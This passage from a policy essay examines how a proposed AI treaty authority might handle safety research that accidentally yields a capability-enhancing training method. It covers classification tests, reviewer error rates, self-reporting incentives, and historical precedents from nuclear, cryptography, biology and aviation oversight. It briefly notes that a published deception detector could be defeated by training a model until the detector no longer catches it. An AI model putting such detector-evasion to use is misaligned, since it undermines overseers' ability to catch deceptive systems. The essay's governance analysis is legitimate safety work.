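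The whitelist could also delay safety techniques. A detector that only reads a finished model needs no approval, because it isn't part of training. But before a developer could use the detector to train a large model, the authority would have to list that technique, and it would need to know how the technique works to judge it. An institute that wants others to build safer models with its discovery therefore has to disclose it to the authority, even if the finding isn't restricted.

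### Classifying by effect or by intent

Suppose a company and the institute discover the same training method. The company wanted cheaper models and the institute wanted a deception detector. If the authority classifies findings by intent, it restricts the company's paper and clears the institute's, although a reader could do the same things with either. If it classifies them by effect, it treats the two papers alike.

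MIRI's later draft goes mostly by effect. Purpose matters mainly at the edges, as with training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the computation thresholds.

US policy on biological research has used both tests. An older definition, quoted in the University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential*, covered research that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The 2026 policy covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of its listed outcomes, which includes failed attempts and outcomes achieved by accident. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes a broader move from a limited list of regulated pathogens toward the potential consequences of the work.

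The case for judging a finding by intent is that researchers know their purpose before they start but can't know their results. Anthropic's researchers, for example, could hardly have foreseen what other designers would do with their work on copying components. If the law had made them responsible for those uses, a sensible laboratory might have avoided interpretability altogether. The weapons conventions also rely partly on purpose.

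The argument for judging a finding by its effect is that readers can use it for purposes the author didn't intend. A safety purpose is also easy to claim and hard to disprove, so a test based on intent would give laboratories a reason to relabel their work as safety research.

Effect seems the better test for deciding who may read a finding. The authority could address much of the serious concern about unpredictable results by counting only direct effects, as the older American definition did. Anthropic could then have published its paper freely, since another team still had to design a new architecture. The institute's analysis would have been restricted, because a developer could apply it immediately.

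Intent is more relevant to punishment. It would be perverse to penalise an institute for an accidental discovery if it honestly classified the finding by what it enables, whatever the purpose of the research, and told the authority. MIRI's draft calls for penalties in proportion to the violation, but has no rule for honest mistakes. Under the American policy, a researcher who fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result may lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A rule like that would give researchers and reviewers good reason to flag anything doubtful.

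### How often reviewers would be wrong

Even good reviewers would flag many unrestricted papers, because restricted findings are rare. Suppose safety researchers submit 1,000 papers in a year, and 20 of them contain a restricted method. Reviewers catch 18 of the 20 (90%) and miss 2. They also wrongly flag 49 of the other 980 (5%). Of the 67 papers they flag, 49 (73%) are not restricted.

The next table compares this with a stricter and a looser review. All the accuracy figures are invented for illustration, and the results are rounded to whole papers.

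| Review | Restricted papers caught | Restricted papers missed | Papers wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: catches 70%, wrongly flags 1% | 14 | 6 | 10 | 42% |
| Original: catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 18 | 2 | 49 | 73% |
| Stricter: catches 95%, wrongly flags 15% | 19 | 1 | 147 | 89% |

The original review catches four more restricted papers than the looser one and wrongly flags 39 more, or about ten for each extra catch. The stricter review catches only one more than the original and wrongly flags another 98. That is worthwhile only if missing one restricted paper would do more harm than holding up 98 harmless ones. This might be true if the missed paper contained a fivefold saving, but it is much less plausible for a 20% saving.

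A second review would help more than a stricter first one. If a separate group with the same accuracy examined the 67 flagged papers, it would keep the restriction on about 16 of the 18 correctly flagged papers and on only two or three of the 49 others. About two more restricted papers would be released by mistake. These estimates assume that the two groups make unrelated errors. Reviewers who work from the same guidance will often misjudge the same papers, so the second group should include people with different expertise.

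Auditing a quarter of cleared papers would not reliably find the restricted ones that reviewers missed. The U.S. Government policy lets its independent body check up to 25% of the statements in which researchers declare that their work is not dangerous. In the original example, 933 papers pass review and two of them are restricted. A random check of a quarter of the 933 has a 44% chance of including at least one of the two (1 − 0.75²). An audit on that scale may still discourage false statements.

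The share of wrong flags also depends on how broadly "restricted" is defined. Under the earlier draft's wording, perhaps 200 of the 1,000 papers would count as restricted. Reviewers as accurate as before would catch 180 of them and wrongly flag 40 of the other 800, so only 18% of their flags would be wrong. They would look far more accurate but would hold back 220 papers instead of 67. An authority could therefore report a low error rate because its definition was too broad.

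### Automatic secrecy for nuclear research

The United States has tried to avoid missing anything by making a whole subject secret in advance. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, all data on making atomic weapons or producing the material for them is Restricted Data unless officials decide that it is safe to release. This applies even if a private citizen works it out at home. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act classifies information by its effect, regardless of the author's purpose or whether the idea is new.

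The best-known challenge to the rule came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the explanation together from unclassified sources. The government obtained a court order to stop publication, then dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether automatic secrecy violates the constitutional right to free speech. The lawsuit also strongly suggested to readers that Morland's account was broadly right. If officials had first asked whether the information was new, they might have seen that a determined reader could already find it.

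Automatic secrecy also caused trouble for ordinary researchers. Officials released little in the early years, and scientists often couldn't tell what they were allowed to discuss. Critics urged the government to publish a detailed list of what was not restricted. MIRI's whitelist does something similar for training runs, but safety researchers would need such a list for publications.

American officials later made an exception for new ways of separating isotopes, a step in producing bomb material. Researchers could work on a new method openly until it showed a reasonable potential to produce useful quantities. This exception resembles the later MIRI draft, which does not restrict small advances. It also requires someone to notice when a method reaches the threshold.

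### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

Cryptography, the study of codes, developed a milder system after early disputes over secrecy. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, warned a professional society that presenting certain papers at its symposium could be a crime. The society went ahead, and the agency's director later denied any attempt at suppression. Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the Patent Office then ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office didn't give him a reason, an end date or instructions for appealing. It withdrew the order in June 1978, after widely reported protests.

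A study group of nine, including mathematicians, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer, then looked for a compromise. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they hadn't been able to judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of them had obtained a security clearance for the work. They recommended that the NSA invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return each paper promptly and explain any changes it wanted, as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors could ignore the result. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

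By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and judged that two of them, or 4%, had implications for national security. It settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The 4% figure is the closest thing to a real rate for the worked example, and it suggests that a competent reviewer can leave nearly all papers unrestricted. But the sample is small, the authors had volunteered, and nobody knows what the NSA missed. The agency worried that a paper with a radical breakthrough might get past it, particularly since journals were reviewing the papers at the same time.

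Wallerstein doubted that the cryptography scheme would transfer easily. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the agency that reviewed the papers used cryptography itself. AI research is far bigger. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend leading AI conferences. The cryptography scheme lasted roughly a decade before commercial interest in cryptography overwhelmed it. A treaty authority might still be able to run a voluntary scheme for a small field such as interpretability if it employed people who could do the research themselves. The appeal committee is worth copying in any case, because outsiders chose most of its members.

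### Deciding before the research begins

The government can also settle the question when it awards a grant. In 1980 the NSA objected to two cryptography proposals, one from Leonard Adleman and one from Ronald Rivest, arguing that publishing the probable results would damage national security. The National Science Foundation funded both. Adleman's grant required him to report anything that might need classification and to delay publishing it for up to sixty days while officials reviewed it.

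Universities feared that officials would use contract clauses like this to control unclassified research. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a 1982 report recommended limits on such clauses. In 1985, President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 established that the results of federally funded fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should use classification where national security required control. Agencies were to consider classification before awarding a grant and to review the work periodically.

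The directive gives researchers a clear rule: they may publish any work that nobody has classified. This suits planned research better than accidental discoveries. An official who read the institute's original proposal would have seen a project on deceptive answers and had no reason to classify it. Only the periodic review could have caught the training method, and only if it took place between the discovery and publication. A treaty that followed the directive would still need a duty like the one in Adleman's grant to report unexpected findings.

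### Institutional review in biology

The biology policy shows how hard it can be to keep a review system running while the rules change. For over a decade, American research institutions had screened some of their own biological research under federal policies. They could apply the same scrutiny more widely if they chose, as ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* notes, though the federal government wouldn't oversee the extra reviews. (ASPR is the preparedness office of the US health department.)

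A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it. The day before, a presidential order required officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline. A week later, the National Institutes of Health described its release in *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which highlights independent, "top-down" assessment of projects that might make a biological agent more dangerous.

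Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review committees. Until agencies have issued guidance and the reviews are in place, the 2025 order still suspends federally funded work that might count as dangerous, some of which will presumably turn out to be harmless. An AI treaty could cause the same delay for every safety laboratory with a doubtful result if its ban took effect before the authority had hired reviewers. The new policy hasn't operated long enough to show how often its reviewers make mistakes.

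### Overclassification

Overclassification means restricting information that doesn't need to be restricted. Reviewers have a reason to overclassify, because a wrongly released paper can cause a scandal, while few people ever learn that a withheld paper was harmless. Nobody can measure overclassification exactly, since outsiders can't read the restricted material, but there is some evidence of it from American government secrecy.

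Much of that evidence comes from patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid an inventor to disclose an invention if publication might harm national security. By 2017 it was keeping 5,784 inventions secret. In the preceding years it had added an average of 117 a year and released about 25. One application, filed in 1936 for a device that encoded messages by hand, stayed secret until 2000, long after the technology was obsolete.

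A late release shows that officials can leave a restriction in place long after the reason for it has gone, but it doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong. The coding device may well have been worth protecting in 1936. Davida's case is better evidence of an original mistake, because the Patent Office lifted the restriction within about two months, and his invention can't have become much less sensitive in that time. Even then, officials may have acted because of bad publicity while still believing they were right.

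Expiry dates alone don't solve the problem. In peacetime, secrecy orders on inventions already lapse unless an agency renews them each year, and agencies evidently renew most of them. Outside reviewers can release material that an agency would withhold. An American appeals panel drawn from several agencies examined the NSA's *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (1973) and a second volume from 1981, and it released some passages that the NSA had withheld while upholding the secrecy of others. But the decision came more than three decades after the first volume was written. That would be far too late for a safety finding that developers need while training the models it concerns.

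## Reporting the finding to the treaty authority

MIRI's draft treaty has only two sentences on the secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. They also require each national agency to provide for containing the discoveries and to share the reports with the Research Controls division. National law or later rules would have to supply everything else.

### The route of a report

If the hypothetical institute decided to report its fivefold saving, it would first contain the material. The researchers would stop circulating the analysis, list everyone who had seen it, and move the files to a computer with no outside connection. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could adapt existing American procedures, such as the Department of Energy's rules for sensitive data and the instructions for cleaning up after classified information reaches the wrong system. The institute should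 lock its records away rather than delete them, so that others can later check when it made the discovery and who had copies.

The institute would then tell its national agency through the secure channel. That agency also imposes the penalties, so researchers with a doubtful result would have to report it to the officials who could punish them for having it.

The agency would forward the report to the Research Controls division, where every member state has a representative. The authority must also give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Once the division had judged the size of the saving, the authority could adjust its thresholds.

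The draft's ban on sharing Banned Research makes no exception for reports to the authority, so reporting a finding could itself breach the ban. A court would presumably give priority to the clause on reporting, but a researcher who might face prison would want written confirmation of that.

### What the draft leaves open

Scher and colleagues think penalties may need to be severe. As precedent, they cite the fines and prison terms for unauthorised disclosure in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In a footnote, they suggest that countries might extend the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. They clearly have deliberate offenders in mind, but the draft contains no immunity for accidental discoveries.

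The draft protects employees who report their employer by forbidding retaliation, cancelling any confidentiality agreement that would silence them, and offering them asylum. It covers people who report violations or activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, so it might not cover someone who reports an innocent accident. It also does not reduce the penalty for an institution that reports itself. By contrast, Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, note that existing schemes for companies tend to reduce the company's penalty and often shield its employees too, while schemes for individual employees are rare.

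The draft also has no provision on whether the safety work may continue. If the method were Banned, any part of the detector project that depended on it would have to stop. Negotiators could avoid this by adding a licence that let named researchers continue that work at a monitored site.

The draft also has no deadline for reporting and no rule on how much detail to include. An institute could comply with either a one-page summary or its complete analysis, and the two carry very different risks.

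### When a self-interested institution would report

In Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, two legal scholars added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement. In that model, people compare the penalty for an act with their chance of being caught. Someone who cares only about penalties will report when

r ≤ p × F

Here r is the sanction for reporting, p is the probability that the authority detects a concealed act, and F is the penalty for concealment. Suppose F is 100. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty for concealment is 0.2 × 100 = 20. The institute would therefore hide its finding if the sanction for reporting were 30 and report it if the sanction were 15. If the chance of detection rose to 40%, the expected penalty would be 40, and the institute would report even if the sanction were 30.

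| Chance of detection | Average cost of concealment | If reporting costs 15 | If reporting costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | Report | Conceal |
| 40% | 40 | Report | Report |

Reports from employees could make the authority much more likely to detect a concealed finding. If ten people know about the finding and each has an independent 5% chance of telling the authority, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This is a reason to protect employees who come forward, even if very few ever do.

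Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of self-reporting. The authority saves money because it does not have to detect people who report themselves, and those people face a known penalty instead of the risk of a larger one. The authority can still deter violations if it sets the penalty for reporting just below the average penalty for concealment, counting cases that go undetected, because a laboratory that planned to break the rules and then confess would gain almost nothing over one that concealed its violation.

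A sanction cannot deter an accidental discovery, because the institute never decided to break a rule. The authority could therefore waive the sanction for institutes that report accidents, as long as officials can distinguish real accidents from deliberate research later described as accidental. They could compare the finding with the research plan that the institute filed before starting work.

The model leaves out several things that matter to a real institute:

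- **Lost research.** Suppose the reporting cost of 30 consists of a legal penalty of 15 and abandoned work worth another 15. Immunity would bring the cost down to 15, and so would a licence to continue. If the abandoned work were worth 25, immunity alone would leave the cost above 20, and the institute would still conceal.
- **Conscience.** Some researchers would report whatever it cost them. Others might conceal for moral reasons, because they feared that the authority would leak the method.
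- **Reputation.** An institute caught hiding a finding could lose its funders and partners, which adds to the penalty. But an honest report may also mark it as a place that produces dangerous results.
- **Delay.** An institute that hesitates for a month has already concealed the finding. If it then faces the full penalty for concealment, it has little reason to come forward, so a late report should still earn some reduction.

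The institute also has to guess the chance of detection. A laboratory that believes the authority rarely catches anyone will behave as if that chance were low, even if it is high.

### Relabelling

The institute could also publish its analysis as ordinary work on deception detection, without mentioning the saving in computation. This may be more tempting than silence, because the researchers get their publication and can say they made an honest mistake if someone objects.

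An institute may lose less by publishing a deliberately mislabelled paper than by staying silent or reporting the finding. Suppose the authority has a 60% chance of noticing the method, since anyone can read the paper. To impose the full penalty of 100, it must also prove that the institute mislabelled the paper on purpose, and it has a 25% chance of doing so. The average penalty is then 0.6 × 0.25 × 100 = 15, while the institute would lose 20 by staying silent and 30 by reporting. Mislabelling would also do the most damage, because every developer could read the paper. These figures are invented, but the problem will arise wherever intent is hard to prove.

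Classifying papers by effect helps to keep such papers out of print, but the authority still has to decide whom to punish. It could require institutes to sign a statement, before publication, describing what a competent reader could do with the result. An institute that had measured a fivefold saving and left it out of the statement would struggle to plead ignorance, because its own records would contain the measurement.

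### Reporting to a rival

Many institutes would object more to who receives their reports than to the penalties. An American laboratory's report would reach the Chinese government, and vice versa. Scher and colleagues accept that their verification system "risks leaking sensitive information".

Reporting the finding is most dangerous if a government intends to cheat, because the institute's method could help it hide a secret project. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with about 10,000 H100 chips but are unsure about one with 1,000. With the method, a project that would have needed 10,000 chips could finish in the same time with 2,000.

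Wide circulation adds to the risk. If representatives of 30 states read the analysis and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it within a year, the chance of a leak would be about 26%, compared with about 4% for four readers. Some of those states might also leave the treaty later, and they would still have the knowledge.

The draft's confidentiality rules conflict. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing a rule from intelligence agencies under which nobody may pass on shared information without its originator's permission. But the authority could not follow this rule if it has to give the United States and China everything. In the earlier version, Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It*, the international authority would itself interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The later draft gives those jobs to the United States and China. The change may reassure the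 two governments, which don't trust each other, but it gives their officials more access to the laboratories' secrets.

The institute still has reasons to report the finding. The two main rivals would receive the method at the same time, so neither would gain a lead from the report itself, and each would know what to look for in the other's data centres. If the institute's own government kept the method to itself, it would have an advantage that the other side might eventually discover. The treaty depends on each side believing that the other isn't hiding such advantages.

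The authority also doesn't need to circulate the whole analysis. To correct a threshold, it needs to know how large the saving is at different model sizes. A few reviewers must see the method to confirm those figures, but they could read it at the institute. The draft has similar protections for training data, including supervised access, access logs, and safeguards against copying. Applying them to reports would require an exception to the rule that the authority withholds nothing from the United States and China. Methods for proving that a finding exists without revealing it could reduce the exposure further.

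This seems a better answer to the objection than silence, though even the bare figure could encourage rivals to search.

### South Korea's late disclosure

States have faced a similar choice under nuclear treaties. Members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must declare their nuclear material to the agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites and materials to check that countries do not divert them to weapons. In August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that government scientists had secretly enriched uranium four years earlier. Enriched uranium can fuel a reactor or, if highly enriched, a bomb. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), the scientists had made only about 200 milligrams, enriched to 10% on average and up to 77%.

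The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* explains that the scientists began with the harmless aim of separating forms of gadolinium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. The laser technique they used can also separate uranium. Their institute did not tell its ministry about the uranium experiment until June 2004. By then South Korea was already in breach of its agreement, because the ministry hadn't reported the experiment. An AI institute that hid a finding could put its government in the same position.

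South Korea's disclosure was not entirely voluntary. It had refused the IAEA's requests to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and it kept insisting that the programme used no nuclear material. In February 2004 it became subject to the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access and requires fuller declarations. It disclosed the enrichment in its first declaration under the protocol. As in Kaplow and Shavell's model, South Korea reported once concealment had become riskier.

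The investigation also uncovered something close to relabelling. In 1982, scientists in Seoul had dissolved irradiated uranium to study how to separate plutonium from it. The following year, South Korea reported the material to the IAEA as a discarded fuel assembly that had never been irradiated. Inspectors found two particles containing plutonium in 1997 and asked about them in 1999, but South Korea did not admit the experiment until March 2004, after further samples confirmed the finding.

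South Korea then cooperated, giving inspectors access to scientists, equipment and sites, and correcting its accounts. It could not provide operating records for the plutonium experiment, and it had dismantled the laboratories that made uranium metal, so the IAEA couldn't confirm how much they had produced. The agency's board expressed "serious concern" but welcomed the cooperation and noted that the quantities were small (IAEA, 2004). It did not refer the case to the UN Security Council.

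Disclosure ended the formal case, but it didn't convince everyone that the government had known nothing, as it claimed. A diplomat cited in *IAEA*, an Arms Control Association news article on the case, said senior officials had probably known, since the work involved 14 government scientists and expensive equipment.

### Iran's concealment and the role of politics

In August 2002, an exile group revealed that Iran had built undeclared nuclear facilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* describes what followed. The IAEA investigated for more than three years, its board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the Security Council later adopted six resolutions against it. The board did not close its inquiry into possible weapons work until December 2015. It found Iran in non-compliance again in June 2025. As of September 2026, the agency had carried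 out almost no inspections in Iran since American and Israeli attacks began in February.

The original concealment explains only part of this. Iran accepted strict limits and extra monitoring in a 2015 deal, and official reports found that it was still complying when a new US administration withdrew in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

South Korea is an American ally and Iran is not, which could explain why the IAEA's board treated them differently. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that South Korea committed the same kinds of violation as Iran. It points out that South Korea used 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal in its undeclared enrichment experiments, and Iran used 8 kilograms of natural uranium in similar ones. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's inspection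 department, also considered South Korea's case effectively one of non-compliance. He thought the board had spared South Korea at least partly for political reasons.

Goldschmidt also discusses Libya and Egypt, which help to separate disclosure from politics.

| Country | How the main undeclared work came out | The board's response |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Government declaration in 2004, after earlier denials | Serious concern, no finding of non-compliance |
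| Libya | Government admission in December 2003 | Finding of non-compliance, with praise for corrective action |
| Egypt | The IAEA identified failures to report | Encouragement to keep cooperating, no finding of non-compliance |
| Iran | Exile group's announcement in 2002 | Finding of non-compliance in 2005, then referral to the Security Council |

Libya provides the best evidence that disclosure matters. It had poor relations with the United States, and it admitted to a nuclear weapons programme, which was far more serious than South Korea's small experiments. Yet the board referred the matter to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and within months the United States had lifted some of its sanctions. But Libya also gave up the entire programme, so it was not rewarded for disclosure alone.

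Even Iran gained something by cooperating. Goldschmidt writes that the IAEA board did not refer Iran to the Security Council in November 2003 mainly because Iran had just agreed to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. Egypt's treatment is evidence against the case for self-reporting, since the IAEA was lenient even though it had identified Egypt's failures itself.

The four cases suggest that a government is likely to be treated more gently if it corrects its record and opens its sites, and that its allies and the scale of its work also matter. Four cases are too few to show how much each factor contributed. Goldschmidt wanted the board to apply one standard to all such cases. An AI treaty would also need a consistent standard, because institutes will hesitate to report if they think leniency depends on which country they are in.

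### American biodefence projects

In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed three secret American projects on defence against biological weapons. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomb. The Pentagon had assembled a small production plant from commercial equipment to learn whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. It also planned to reproduce a modified form of anthrax that Russian scientists had described.

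The government replied that the work was purely defensive and complied with the Biological Weapons Convention. The projects could have produced safety findings, such as how to spot a hidden germ plant. But the United States had left the projects out of the annual declarations that convention members make to build confidence in one another. Some arms control experts argued that copying a weapon breached the convention whatever the purpose, and that the United States would have condemned another country for doing the same.

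Suspicion grew because the United States had rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the convention in July 2001, and critics now wondered whether it had done so to protect these projects. Officials had given other reasons, including the risk to commercial secrets and doubts that inspections would catch cheats. The damage to trust is hard to separate from anger at that decision.

The United States faced no formal penalty because there was no inspectorate to pursue a complaint, and a powerful country can ignore criticism that a small institute could not. The case is still relevant to AI safety research because outsiders who learned about the work from a newspaper could not easily tell protective work from weapons work. An early declaration in general terms would have made the government's explanation more credible without revealing technical details.

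### Protected reporting in aviation

Aviation has a reporting system designed to overcome the fear of punishment. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance to descend, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing, but their company had warned only its own pilots.

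The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 and has received more than two million reports.

A pilot who makes a mistake sends NASA an account of what happened. NASA returns a slip that proves the date of the report. It removes names and other identifying details from the report and passes on warnings about hazards. The FAA's rules forbid it to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

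The FAA may still learn of the mistake another way and record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot sent the report within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years.

An AI treaty could copy several of these rules. Each country could choose a body with no power to punish to receive reports. An institute that reported an accidental discovery within ten days would escape penalties and get a dated receipt as proof. The protection would not cover deliberate work on a banned capability. A laboratory that kept making such discoveries by accident would lose automatic protection, as a pilot with a recent violation does.

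Anonymous reporting would work less well here than in aviation. NASA can remove a pilot's name and still publish a useful warning, because the hazard is usually common to many flights. The treaty authority needs to know which institute holds a dangerous method so it can check that the material is contained. Rivals could also often guess which laboratory had made a particular discovery, because few may be capable of it.

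The two systems also handle different kinds of information. When pilots learn about a confusing approach to an airport, flying becomes safer for everyone, so NASA has good reason to spread the lesson. If a report described a fivefold saving in training computation, the receiving body would have to protect its contents as well as its author. Aviation analysts can also look for patterns across huge numbers of reports, while an AI authority might receive only a handful a year. A single leak or unfair prosecution could convince the few institutes involved that reporting was a mistake.

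## Keeping the finding secret

An institute can suppress its finding by keeping it from both the public and the treaty authority. Some forms of suppression end the method's use, while others let it continue in secret.

### Forms of suppression

The hypothetical institute could abandon the work, report nothing and start another project. This takes little effort, but old drafts stay on unsecured laptops, and the researchers still remember how to train a model with a fifth of the computation. A researcher who joins a company may take the method there.

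Destroying the records would stop anyone from stealing them, but the researchers would still remember the finding. The institute would also lose its only proof of what it found and what it did afterwards. The IAEA had this difficulty in South Korea, where it couldn't confirm how much uranium metal the dismantled laboratories had produced.

If the institute locks the records away instead, it can keep using the deception detector in its own work and still disclose the finding later. But it has to protect the files for as long as the method remains dangerous, and a single successful theft would give the method away.

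The institute could also train its own models with the method and tell nobody. MIRI's draft requires no approval for training runs below 10²² FLOP. With a fivefold saving, a run just under that limit would produce a model that previously took about 5×10²² FLOP, which is well inside the range where inspectors check the code. Even if the method never leaked, the ban would have failed at this institute because the institute would be using it. If the institute released the model, or someone stole a copy, other people would get the extra capability without needing the method.

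A safety institute might have a respectable reason to use a finding privately, such as wanting more capable models to study. A company that only wanted to beat its rivals would behave the same way, and outsiders can't tell the two apart. They also can't easily tell whether an institution is using a finding privately or keeping it locked in an archive.

### Testing the case for secrecy

The argument for secrecy is that publishing a method is irreversible, while an institute that keeps it secret can still publish later. This argument depends on other people not having the finding, on their being able to use it if they did, and on secrecy hindering defenders less than it hinders misusers.

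*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a framework for comparing how much a disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, whose largest versions OpenAI had held back in 2019 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The framework deals mainly with deliberate misuse and leaves out the wider benefits of open science, so an institution can't decide whether to publish from the framework alone.

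Secrecy achieves little if the people it is meant to stop would find the method themselves or get it from one another. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of GPT-2, partly to show that withholding OpenAI's model was futile. But OpenAI had already described the model, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that far more people can rebuild a system from a paper than could have had the original idea. The students' success is therefore weak evidence of how soon another group would rediscover a fivefold saving that nobody had announced.

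A treaty would stop law-abiding laboratories from looking for such methods, but not a secret government project, which the institute has most reason to fear.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, often made by researchers, that publishing does no harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing. Every laboratory could use that excuse, so they want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to adopt. That test also counts against suppression, because if every laboratory hid its restricted findings, the treaty authority would be regulating a technology it no longer understood.

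The second premise, that others could use the finding, depends on the reader. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. A leading AI company may already have something like the institute's method, and most hobbyists couldn't run a large training project even with instructions. A mid-sized company or a modest government programme would gain the most. Who falls in the zone also depends on what is published. An insight mainly helps strong research groups, working code helps weaker ones, and a finished model helps people who can't afford to train their own.

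The third premise, about who loses more from silence, depends on whether knowing about a danger helps anyone stop it. The first four rows of this table use Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, and the last applies the same test to the institute.

| Dangerous knowledge | Best defence | How the defence spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software | A patch, often ready within weeks | Automatic updates |
| A way to copy a building's master key | A different lock system | Building by building |
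| How to make a new virus | A vaccine, if one is possible | Person by person |
| How to enrich uranium | None that is adequate | Not applicable |
| The institute's training method | A lower limit on training computation | By order of the treaty authority, if it knows |

Some researchers who released language models after GPT-2 borrowed their reasoning from software security. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers need access to dangerous tools in order to build protections against them. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that this approach works for software because patches are quick and complete, whereas people often use AI to exploit ordinary social habits. In one case they cite, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice.

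Detection may not solve the problem. The team behind Grover, a system that writes fake news articles, built a detector for its output. When the team used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. The institute should expect something similar if it publishes its deception detector, because a developer could train a model until the detector no longer catches it. Publishing even the part of the finding that looks safe therefore carries some risk.

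Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would worsen security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They support this with arguments and examples, not measurements. Under their framework, the effect of disclosure also depends on who receives the knowledge, which matters more to the institute than their overall conclusion. The main defence against cheaper training is a lower threshold, which only the authority can impose. Keeping the method from the public might well pass their test, but keeping it from the authority fails because the authority would not know to lower the threshold.

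### The unilateralist's curse

The institute's silence also does nothing to stop another group with the same finding from publishing it. Suppose N groups have the finding and each independently publishes with probability p. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With ten groups and a 10% chance for each, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With twenty groups it is 88%.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains how well-meaning people can do harm by acting alone. In its model, every group wants to publish only if publication would benefit the world, but each makes a random error when it estimates the benefit. The most optimistic group therefore determines whether the finding is published. If publication is mildly harmful, and each group has a 16% chance of mistaking it for beneficial, the chance that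 at least one of four groups publishes is about 50%.

The formula assumes that the groups decide independently, but shared influences can make it less likely that any of them publishes. Suppose all ten groups follow the same expert advice. Half the time the advice is permissive and each group has a 20% chance of publishing, and half the time it is strict and nobody publishes. Each group's average chance is still 10%, but the chance that at least one publishes falls from 65% to about 45%. If all ten always made the same decision, it would be 10%.

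The risk that another group will publish is higher still because a group that suspects a rival is about to publish may hurry to get the credit, and one that decides against publication this year may change its mind next year. The institute also can't know how many groups have the finding, because those that suppress it don't announce it. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat kept quiet about the possibility of an explosive chain reaction in uranium while assuming, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments.

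Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could pool their evidence, though in this case sharing the evidence may be the disputed act. They could require a larger expected benefit before publishing, and raise that requirement as the number of groups grows. Or they could defer to a majority vote or an existing institution. National institutions don't fully solve the problem, because the country most in favour of publication would allow it. A treaty authority could decide for all the member states.

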